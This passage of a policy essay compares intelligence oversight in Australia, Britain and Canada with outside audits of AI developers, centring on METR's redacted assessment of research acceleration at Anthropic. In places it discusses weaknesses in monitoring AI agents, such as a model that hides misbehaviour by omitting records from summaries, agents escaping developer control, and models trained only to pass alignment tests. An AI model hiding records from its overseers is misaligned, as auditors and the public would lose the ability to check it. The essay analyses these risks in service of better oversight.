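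The Act does not require the Attorney-General to tell the public that anything is missing. British law is better on this point. The prime minister can remove material from the annual report of the judge who oversees surveillance, but must tell parliament whether the published version leaves anything out.

| Document | Who receives it | Who can remove material | Permitted reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
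| Inquiry report | The agency's head and the minister; sometimes the prime minister and Attorney-General | The Inspector-General | Tax information; matters that concern only other agencies |
| Response to a complainant | The complainant and the minister | The Inspector-General and the agency's head, who must agree on the wording | Security, defence, foreign relations, law enforcement, privacy, commercial confidentiality, fair trial |
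| Annual report, full version | The Attorney-General and the Leader of the Opposition | Nobody | None |
| Annual report, public version | Parliament and the public | The Attorney-General | Security, defence, foreign relations, law enforcement operations, privacy |

The office can also publish an unclassified account of an inquiry, as it did after its inquiry into Mamdouh Habib's detention. These accounts give much more detail than a paragraph in the annual report, but they are rare because formal inquiries are rare.

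### The parliamentary committee

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security has members from both houses and a government majority. It reviews the agencies' spending and administration, and examines proposed security laws. Its governing statute bars it from reviewing particular operations or the agencies' sources and methods. Its members can vote in parliament on the agencies' powers, but they cannot read the operational files that are available to the Inspector-General.

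The committee has no general right to the Inspector-General's reports either. The IGIS Act notes two kinds that it may receive: those on authorisations meant to identify a journalist's source, and those on the customer data that telecommunications companies must keep. Otherwise the committee depends largely on the annual report and on what the Inspector-General can tell it in hearings and briefings.

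The committee's new power to request an inquiry partly closes this gap. A member who hears a troubling rumour about an operation can try to persuade the committee to ask the inspector-general, who can read the file, to investigate. The 2017 review that proposed this power also proposed that the committee, the prime minister and the responsible minister receive a report of the resulting inquiry. Otherwise, the committee could request an inquiry and never learn what it found.

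### Why the findings are not binding

Jessup points out that an inquiry report is not like a court order, because the Inspector-General belongs to the executive branch and is writing to others within it. Australia's constitution makes it hard to give these reports the force of court orders. In *Brandy v Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission* (1995), the High Court struck down a scheme that made a human rights body's decisions enforceable as if a court had made them, because only courts may exercise judicial power. A law that let the Inspector-General order ASIO to compensate a complainant might fail for the same reason.

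Another reason to leave the decision with ministers is that they have to answer to parliament for the agencies. If an Inspector-General could give the agencies orders, a minister could tell parliament that the matter was outside the minister's control.

If an agency ignores a report, the Inspector-General can raise the matter with the minister and then, in a further report, with the Attorney-General. METR's findings do not bind AI companies either, but METR has no minister to turn to if a company ignores them.

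### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest outside report so far on one AI company's internal work. If models do most of the work of building better models, a company might improve them faster than anyone can check that they are safe.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis.

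METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

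The result also depended on choices that reasonable analysts might make differently, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on those choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other companies do.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80 percent. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

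News reports can easily leave out some of this detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower because it concerned well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. A model can improve quickly at these tasks without improving as much at deciding which research is worth doing.

The result seems to have surprised METR's team. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they had not expected substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for, and suggests that it learned something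 new from the internal data.

### What Anthropic removed

Most of METR's best evidence is missing from the published report, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It could also freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed.

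METR reported that it had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be the most important conclusion in the report, because a one-time doubling is much less worrying than a pace that keeps rising. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks, so an outside expert who doubts the conclusion can examine little of the reasoning behind it.

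Readers also cannot tell how much the private evidence affected METR's main estimate. The published analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, while METR's rough range was 1.3 to 3. METR may have discounted the lowest figures because of the private evidence or for other reasons.

Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the private evidence strengthened its case. That is plausible, but much of the evidence was ambiguous, and another expert who read the same files might have been more alarmed or less.

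Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, that the evidence could speed up other developers, is both a commercial reason and a reasonable safety argument. Someone who wants AI development to slow down should not want every company to learn how Anthropic sped it up. But the commercial and safety reasons justify the same redactions, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

METR's pilot with four developers earlier in the year had needed much less secrecy. METR's report on the pilot stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment may have needed more secrecy because it examined how a company does its research, which is what its rivals most want to know, whereas the pilot examined whether AI agents could escape their developers' control.

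In one respect, the public learned more about Anthropic than it would have about ASIO. METR named the company, gave a number and explained that most of the best evidence was missing. Australians have no comparable right to know how much the Attorney-General has deleted from the Inspector-General's annual report.

### One risk report in two versions

Anthropic publishes redacted reports on the risks of its own models and has shared fuller versions with METR. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, summarising Anthropic's argument and describing the redactions in the public version.

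Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why this is useful. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

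METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main measures. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would probably have imagined something like 1.5, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above 2. The Inspector-General's staff would recognise the problem of a statement that is literally true but misleading, which is closer to a failure of propriety than to a breach of law.

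METR published its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as its main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not writing on its behalf, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

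Anthropic apparently let METR disclose the more cautious private wording, although it could have removed that wording as non-public information. The public had to wait from August until November to learn about it. The head of an Australian intelligence agency would have seen the criticism in draft and could have answered it in the final report, and the minister would have read both sides. Anthropic, by contrast, had no obligation to explain why it still preferred "not yet by a factor of 2".

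### The terms each company offers

In September 2026, Amodei promised that outside evaluators would have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later, using the phrase "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that published findings could give away trade secrets.

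The promises and the negotiations may be compatible, since a company can let an evaluator write "the risk is high" and still object to a paragraph about its training methods. But evaluators need some of those paragraphs to show that their conclusions are sound. Editorial independence protects only the evaluator's opinion if the company can remove every fact that supports it.

The companies have since settled on broadly similar terms. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it wanted evaluators to share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes reported. The November assessment best shows how that power works in practice.

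Under the terms OpenAI announced in mid-November, its four assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can be sensible if a report describes a security flaw the company has not yet fixed, but it can also make a report useless. If Apollo found a serious problem in a model the week before its release, and OpenAI asked for two months to consider the draft, millions of people might be using the model before they could read the warning.

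Evaluators and companies would reduce many of these problems by copying the Australian rule on comments, so that a company could attach its reply to a report but not change the criticism. Their agreement could also limit redactions to listed harms, as the IGIS Act does, and set a deadline for requesting them. "Any non-public information" covers much more than information that would help an attacker or a rival, because it includes anything embarrassing that the company has not already admitted.

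Evaluators' contracts should routinely give them the right to disclose that a report has been redacted. This does no harm to a company whose redactions are minor, and it keeps readers from mistaking a heavily edited report for a complete one. METR already insists on this right under a policy it published in October. A less established evaluator would find it harder to insist, especially if it depended on the company for its next contract.

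### Who could read the full text

After an Australian inquiry, a minister outside the agency receives the findings without redactions by the agency. METR could give its complete evidence only to Anthropic, which already had it. If a redacted passage had described something that required urgent action, METR could have published its conclusion, but no official would have received the facts behind it. The Illinois audits will not solve this problem, because the developer can redact the copy that officials see.

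The most obvious recipient for an unredacted audit report is a senior government official. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce who could see one on request. Such an official would be most like an Australian minister, because the government could act on the findings. Companies would worry about leaks, and about officials who later work for a rival. A White House that wants American AI to advance quickly might also ignore evidence of danger, or pass evidence of rapid progress to people who would use it to go faster. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, so its officials may not be eager to restrain one of the country's most valuable industries.

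Congress could read the full text instead. Mowshowitz suggests that it should want to see METR's complete report, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. Members of both parties could then learn what the administration might prefer to ignore, which is also an advantage of giving the Leader of the Opposition a copy. Unlike an Under Secretary, Congress can also change the law.

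Secrets would be harder to protect in Congress. The Constitution shields members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in its proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later ruled that he could not be prosecuted for doing so. A committee can reduce the risk by meeting in private and letting members read documents without taking copies. Members would also need staff who can interpret training data, but Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A subpoena would provide only one set of documents, whereas an Australian minister automatically receives each new inquiry report.

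The full report could also go to the company's directors. They can already demand almost any internal document, and they can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI has a safety committee that can hold back a model, and Anthropic has a trust whose members own no shares and choose some of its directors. Companies would object least to these readers because no secrets would leave the company. But directors are part of the organisation under review, and some might have approved the decision that the evaluator is criticising. They should get the full report, much as ASIO's head should, but they do not fill the role of a minister.

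A judge or independent expert could have the smaller job of reading the full report and deciding whether each redaction was justified. Anthropic now decides this itself, whereas ASIO has no say over what the Attorney-General deletes from the annual report. The company would have to explain, for example, why a figure for its total computing power would help a rival who could estimate it from public information. The judge or expert might let METR publish the trend in a measurement but keep the method secret.

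This would be fairly cheap and would reveal the secrets to few extra people. But the referee would often have to rely on the company's account of what was commercially valuable, and would have no power to act on a danger described in a justified redaction. They would need a legal duty to report that danger to somebody who could act.

A second evaluator could also help because METR might have misread the evidence. METR found much of it open to several interpretations, so a team from another organisation could read the same material and say publicly whether it agreed. If one team estimated a speed-up of 2 and the other 1.3, readers would learn more about the uncertainty than from either team's confidence range. The teams should write down their estimates before comparing notes, so that the less confident one does not simply follow the other.

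All of these choices leave the public relying on somebody else's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor foundation for safety standards. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before companies have made clear claims that anybody can verify.

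This objection has more force for AI than for intelligence. An inspector's finding that a warrant had expired does not rest on new science. But when METR reports that nothing seems likely to slow Anthropic's research down, other researchers would want to check its measurements, try other methods and look for mistakes. An official who reads the evidence in confidence can decide whether to act on it, but cannot replace criticism from the whole field.

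Delayed publication would meet part of Cotra's objection. Commercial secrets in AI lose value quickly, because rivals discover the same methods and newer models replace the old ones. A law could require a company to deposit the unredacted report with an official and release most of it after perhaps two years, unless the company could show that a passage was still sensitive. Outside researchers could then see whether METR had interpreted the 2026 evidence correctly and how much the redactions had mattered. The evidence would arrive too late to affect decisions about the models it described, but it would help people judge how far to trust METR's next report.

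## What intelligence overseers have achieved, and with how many people

Intelligence overseers have published findings for decades, so there is more evidence about their effect than about METR's. Agencies usually correct routine mistakes once an overseer knows about them. There is much less evidence about serious misconduct, and a journalist exposed the fault in one of the most serious recent British cases.

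### What ASIO changed

After ASIO found that it had failed to tell Australia Post about ten authorisations to intercept mail, it proposed to change its internal procedures, give the Attorney-General extra reports, advise Australia Post and review its arrangements with the company. The Inspector-General's office accepted the plan and said that inspectors would check the results. Oversight should work roughly like this once a failure has come to light.

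Inspectors found shortcomings in ASIO's efforts to prevent sexual harassment when they checked how six agencies were meeting a duty that parliament created in 2022. They recommended that ASIO write a comprehensive action plan and improve its training, policies, evaluation and risk management. ASIO had already taken some extra measures, and the office plans to return to the subject.

A smaller case shows why return visits matter. ASIO officers sometimes work under assumed identities, with official documents in false names. In 2024–25 ASIO investigated a copying error in a request for such documents and found that someone had noticed it several years earlier but had not fully corrected it. ASIO then cancelled the identity.

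IGIS placed that year's breaches "towards the less serious end of the spectrum" and said agencies readily corrected them. The Inspector-General did not need to complain to ministers about any agency's response to an inquiry. But agencies gave up little by fixing these problems. ASIO, for example, loses little by notifying the post office. A recommendation that required an agency to give up a valuable source or method would better test its willingness to accept correction, and the public rarely hears about such recommendations.

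The inquiry into Mamdouh Habib's detention concerned a graver matter, but it came years after the events. Pakistan arrested Habib in October 2001, and he was held for months in Egypt, where he says interrogators tortured him, before the Americans took him to Guantánamo. He had publicly accused Australian officials of involvement for years before Julia Gillard requested the inquiry. In a report published in 2012, the Inspector-General at the time, Vivienne Thom, found no evidence that Australian agencies had taken part in his transfer to Egypt. She recommended that the government apologise to his wife for failing to keep her properly informed.

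### MI5, GCHQ and the Canadian service

In 2020 an officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told a BBC reporter that a violent neo-Nazi was an MI5 informant. The government went to court in 2022 to stop the BBC from identifying the man, known as Agent X. MI5 gave sworn evidence that it had neither confirmed nor denied his role. The reporter knew this was false and had records of the conversations. The BBC exposed the contradiction in February 2025, and that July the High Court ruled that it could not rely on MI5's later investigations.

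A year later, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which investigates allegations against the intelligence services, found that MI5 had misled three courts, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer* (2026). The tribunal blamed "systemic failures" for the missed chances to correct the false account. MI5 had already apologised to Agent X's former partner, whom he had allegedly attacked, and paid her compensation. The Home Secretary promised tighter oversight. ABC News also mentions a 2025 report that MI5 had protected a spy inside the Irish Republican Army while knowing that police wanted him for murder, and had suppressed the truth for decades.

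A routine inspector might well have missed the lie about Agent X, because checking whether MI5 had handled the informant lawfully would have given no obvious reason to compare his file with a witness statement in a lawsuit against the BBC. The reporter could disprove the statement because he had been on the other end of the phone. AI auditors could likewise ask outsiders for their records. If a company says that its agent entered another firm's computers only once, the other firm's logs may show whether that is true.

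Overseers can also find a problem and struggle to get it fixed. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, cannot account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other storage devices (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says*). Some may hold data from interception or hacking, though there is no allegation that an adversary has obtained any. In October 2026, several years after the underlying issues first came up, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, said GCHQ still did not clearly understand how many devices were missing, where they were or whether it could recover them. His office was "disappointed" by how long GCHQ had taken. The problem persisted even though Leveson's office is more powerful than its Australian counterpart, as its judges must approve most of the agencies' intrusive warrants.

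The Canadian case is better evidence for the value of oversight. Canadian law lets designated employees of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service commit certain offences while collecting information, within limits. *Watchdog finds problems with spy service's use of legal authority to commit offences* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that the country's review agency examined how the service used this authority in 2022 and 2023, and found that the service may not have complied with the law. A reviewer who looks for breaches in such operations may be the only person likely to find one.

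| Case | Who brought it to light | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIO's failures to notify Australia Post | ASIO | From 2014 | Late 2025 |
| ASIO's work on preventing harassment | The Inspector-General's inspectors | Up to 2024–25 | Late 2025 |
| MI5's false evidence | A BBC reporter | From 2022 | February 2025, with official findings in July 2026 |
| GCHQ's missing devices | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office | Over several years | October 2026 |
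| Canadian officers' use of authority to commit offences | The Canadian review agency | 2022 and 2023 | September 2026 |

Part of these delays was probably spent preparing a version safe to publish, so ministers may have known the findings sooner. Even so, this kind of oversight is unlikely to produce public findings within months.

### Why few findings can mean several things

Jessup thinks the most egregious breach of the law that an Australian intelligence agency has publicly acknowledged happened shortly before the IGIS Act. In November 1983, trainee ASIS officers with masks and guns staged a mock hostage rescue at the Sheraton Hotel in Melbourne without telling the hotel. They broke down a door and threatened staff, who called the police. Nothing comparable has become public since the office was created. The office may deserve some of the credit, but agencies may also have become better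 at keeping their failures out of public view.

A low number of findings is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose one agency commits ten breaches in a year and its inspectors detect eight, while another commits 80 and its weaker inspectors also detect eight. A reader who compared the two overseers' reports would think the agencies broke the rules equally often. If the second overseer could publish only half of its findings, the agency with more breaches would appear to have fewer.

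Secrecy keeps much of this work out of public view. IGIS's *Publications* explains that the office generally cannot release the full text of its inquiry and inspection reports, and summarises them in its annual report instead. The page lists two full reports, a 2024 review of how agencies use AI and a 2021 review of how they apply security classifications. Both were preliminary inquiries. The agencies also check the parts of the annual report that concern them, to confirm that publication would not harm security.

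An overseer could estimate how many breaches it misses by having two teams inspect the same files separately. Suppose one team finds 12 breaches and the other finds 10, including six that the first team also found. The second team has then found half of the breaches the first team found. If it also found about half of all breaches, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain undiscovered.

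This estimate is usually too low, because some breaches are hard for anyone to find. Both teams would probably have missed ASIO's failures to notify Australia Post, which left no record. But the estimate would be better than just a count of the breaches found, and the method would suit AI companies well. Two evaluators could attack the same monitoring system independently and use the overlap between the weaknesses they found to estimate how many they had missed.

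IGIS judged that it had fully achieved four of its five objectives for 2024–25, but many of the targets concerned procedure, such as whether it had sent reports promptly. It will now track the share of its recommendations that agencies accept and the share they act on within 12 months. It has not set targets for these measures yet because it wants a year of data first.

The new measures are more useful, but they have weaknesses. If the office completes one inquiry in a year and makes four recommendations, each recommendation changes the result by 25 percentage points. An overseer could also score 100 percent by recommending only what the agencies already planned to do. It would also help to publish how many of the serious faults that became public were already known to the overseer. By that measure, MI5's false evidence would count as a failure and GCHQ's missing devices as a partial success.

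American inspectors general can show results more easily because much of their work concerns waste and fraud. National Law Review reports that they identified nearly $66 billion in potential savings in the 2025 fiscal year and supported almost 4,000 prosecutions, even though the president had begun dismissing them by then. Potential savings are not the same as money recovered, but they can be measured. Nobody can put a dollar value on officers obeying a warrant, or on a repaired monitor preventing an AI agent from escaping.

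### Cooperation and capture

Margaret Stone, Inspector-General from 2015 to 2020, argued for closer collaboration with the agencies in a 2021 article on promoting compliance, trust and accountability. The practical argument is that agencies know far more about their own mistakes than any inspector can, and will reveal more of them to an inspector they trust than to one who treats every admission as a scandal. Jessup says trust between inspectors and agencies helped create the habit of self-reporting.

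The figures for ASIO support this. In 2024–25 the office confirmed 24 breaches that ASIO had reported, while its own inspections of ASIO led to only two findings. The comparison slightly overstates the value of self-reporting, because many of the reported breaches were minor. Inspections that find nothing also have some value, since officers may behave better when they expect to be inspected.

The danger is capture, in which overseers gradually adopt the outlook of the people they oversee, even if they aren't corrupt. They may spend years in the same secure buildings as the agency's staff, hear mostly the agency's side and come to admire people who do difficult work. They may then accept an explanation that an outsider would question.

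The office's technical adviser is seconded from the intelligence community, and the office has considered making this a permanent rotation to keep its knowledge current. It recruits other staff through secondments from the agencies too. A seconded adviser understands the technology but may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues they will soon rejoin. If an AI auditor's only machine learning expert were on loan from Anthropic, few people would trust the auditor's report on Anthropic.

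The office also agrees with ASIO very often. ASIO concluded, after taking legal advice, that four of its reported incidents had broken no law, and the office agreed each time. ASIO's lawyers may have been right. In most of the other cases, ASIO had concluded that it was at fault, so the office's agreement did not excuse ASIO. But readers cannot tell from the published summaries how rigorously anyone tested the legal advice.

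In the MI5 case, three courts relied on a false sworn statement from a service they were used to trusting. The case suggests that an overseer can discuss remedies with an agency in a friendly way but should check the facts without its help. An AI evaluator with access like the Inspector-General's could listen to a company's explanation of an incident, then check it against the logs before accepting it.

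### Forty-nine people for six agencies

The office had five staff in 1987, according to *New powers for intelligence watchdog will test its bite* (Burgess, 2023). Its funding has since grown faster than its workforce. It had money for 58 positions in 2023–24 but only 39 employees at the end of that year. In 2024–25 it averaged 43.48 staff, less than two thirds of its target of 68.5. It had 49 employees on 30 June 2025.

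Security clearances take a long time, other employers want the same people, and some staff leave. In mid-2025 the post of Assistant Inspector-General in charge of agency oversight was empty while the chosen candidate waited for a clearance. Pay probably makes hiring harder too. The 17 people in the office's largest grade earned between A$121,089 and A$134,987 a year, which is a good public service salary, but an experienced AI researcher can earn several times as much at a frontier developer.

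The office then had to start overseeing four more agencies in June 2026. It is moving existing staff to cover them while it recruits, so for now its inspectors may have less time for ASIO and the other agencies it already oversaw.

| Overseer | Number of people | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector-General's office, June 2025 | 49 | Six agencies, and a small part of the work of two more |
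| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Risks from one developer's models and research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6, for four months | Whether models try to subvert control |
| A public AI auditor, as proposed by Stein and colleagues | Possibly hundreds | Advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States |

These numbers understate the gap. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year of work. The Inspector-General's office had more than 40 person-years available in 2024–25, although that included its lawyers, managers and administrators.

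Stein and colleagues base their estimate on the size of public regulators in other industries, including nuclear safety and life sciences. They think a public auditor should grow with the risk, size and concentration of the AI industry. They call their figures rough first estimates and say a bigger industry does not necessarily need more audits. Still, a staff of hundreds is plausible for a government that intends to test models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no power to regulate companies, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

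The Australian ratio gives a lower figure. The 2017 independent review counted about 7,000 people in the ten intelligence agencies. An office of 49 would have one person for about every 140 agency employees, though the agencies have grown since then. At that ratio, a developer with 4,000 employees would need about 29 overseers, almost five times as many as METR has at Anthropic.

The number of employees is a poor measure of how much there is to check at a company where AI agents do much of the work. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million tasks a week and a person needs ten minutes to read the record of one. Six evaluators who each spent 35 hours a week reading would get through 1,260 records, or about one in 800. Twice as many evaluators would still read only about one in 400. They would need software to choose which records a person should read.

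### An overseer that does not use AI

The Inspector-General's office states that it does not use AI in its oversight work, although it has begun to explore other uses (IGIS, 2026). In the August 2026 version of that statement, recorded in APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security*, the office describes limited tests for corporate, policy and legal work, with one approved tool on the network of the Attorney-General's Department. It attributes its caution to national security and limited resources, and expects people to keep making the final decisions.

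This is sensible for an office that reads top secret files, and a few dozen people can still inspect a useful sample of warrants by hand. But it leaves staff with little daily experience of AI when they review agencies that use it to search large amounts of data. New Zealand's Inspector-General had to study the subject before inspecting it. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) describes a two-part review that began with research into regulation, likely uses and the difficulties of overseeing AI.

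An auditor of AI developers would have to use AI and choose which company's models to use. METR used Anthropic's models to analyse Anthropic's data. That was convenient, but a model disposed to hide misbehaviour could leave the worst records out of its summary. Using a rival company's model would reduce this risk, if the developer allowed its records to leave its premises or the auditor could run the rival's model there.

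People could also check the software by reading a random sample of the records it marks as harmless. The sample would have to be large, as in tests for rare behaviour. If people read 300 of 100,000 such records and found them all harmless, nearly 1,000 of the rest could still plausibly be harmful.

### Reviews that take too long

An inspector in 2026 can still read a warrant from 2022 and tell whether officers stayed within it. Even then, the finding can lead to compensation, discipline or a better procedure for future warrants. A finding about an AI model loses value faster. If a company replaces its best model every four months, it will have released three newer ones by the time a year-long review ends.

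Overseers can work faster when the task is narrow. The Australian office reviews each of ASIO's special intelligence operations as soon as ASIO notifies it. Jessup finished the preliminary inquiry into agencies' use of AI in about four months, though mainly by relying on written questions. Full inquiries take longer, and the office has only now begun to track their average length so it can set a target.

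METR has been faster than most intelligence overseers. Its view of the risks from Anthropic's July models came out after 16 weeks. But a company can train another model in that time, and the people most exposed to a dangerous model would have wanted the warning in July.

An AI auditor should therefore review different things at different speeds. It could review a new internal agent within days of its launch and warn officials about anything urgent before finishing its report. It could take a year over questions whose answers change slowly, such as who may overrule the safety team or whether the company fixed last year's faults. MI5's trouble with the courts lasted through several years of hearings because nobody corrected the original account, and a company can repeat the same mistake with one model after another.

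Slow reviews work only if the company keeps what the auditor will need. Governments routinely keep old warrants, but a developer may delete an old model or overwrite the settings of its monitor. A law could require the developer to preserve each important model, with its safeguards and logs, for perhaps three years, so that the auditor could rerun it under the original conditions. Without such a rule, a company could prevent the auditor from investigating an awkward question by releasing an upgrade and deleting the old version.
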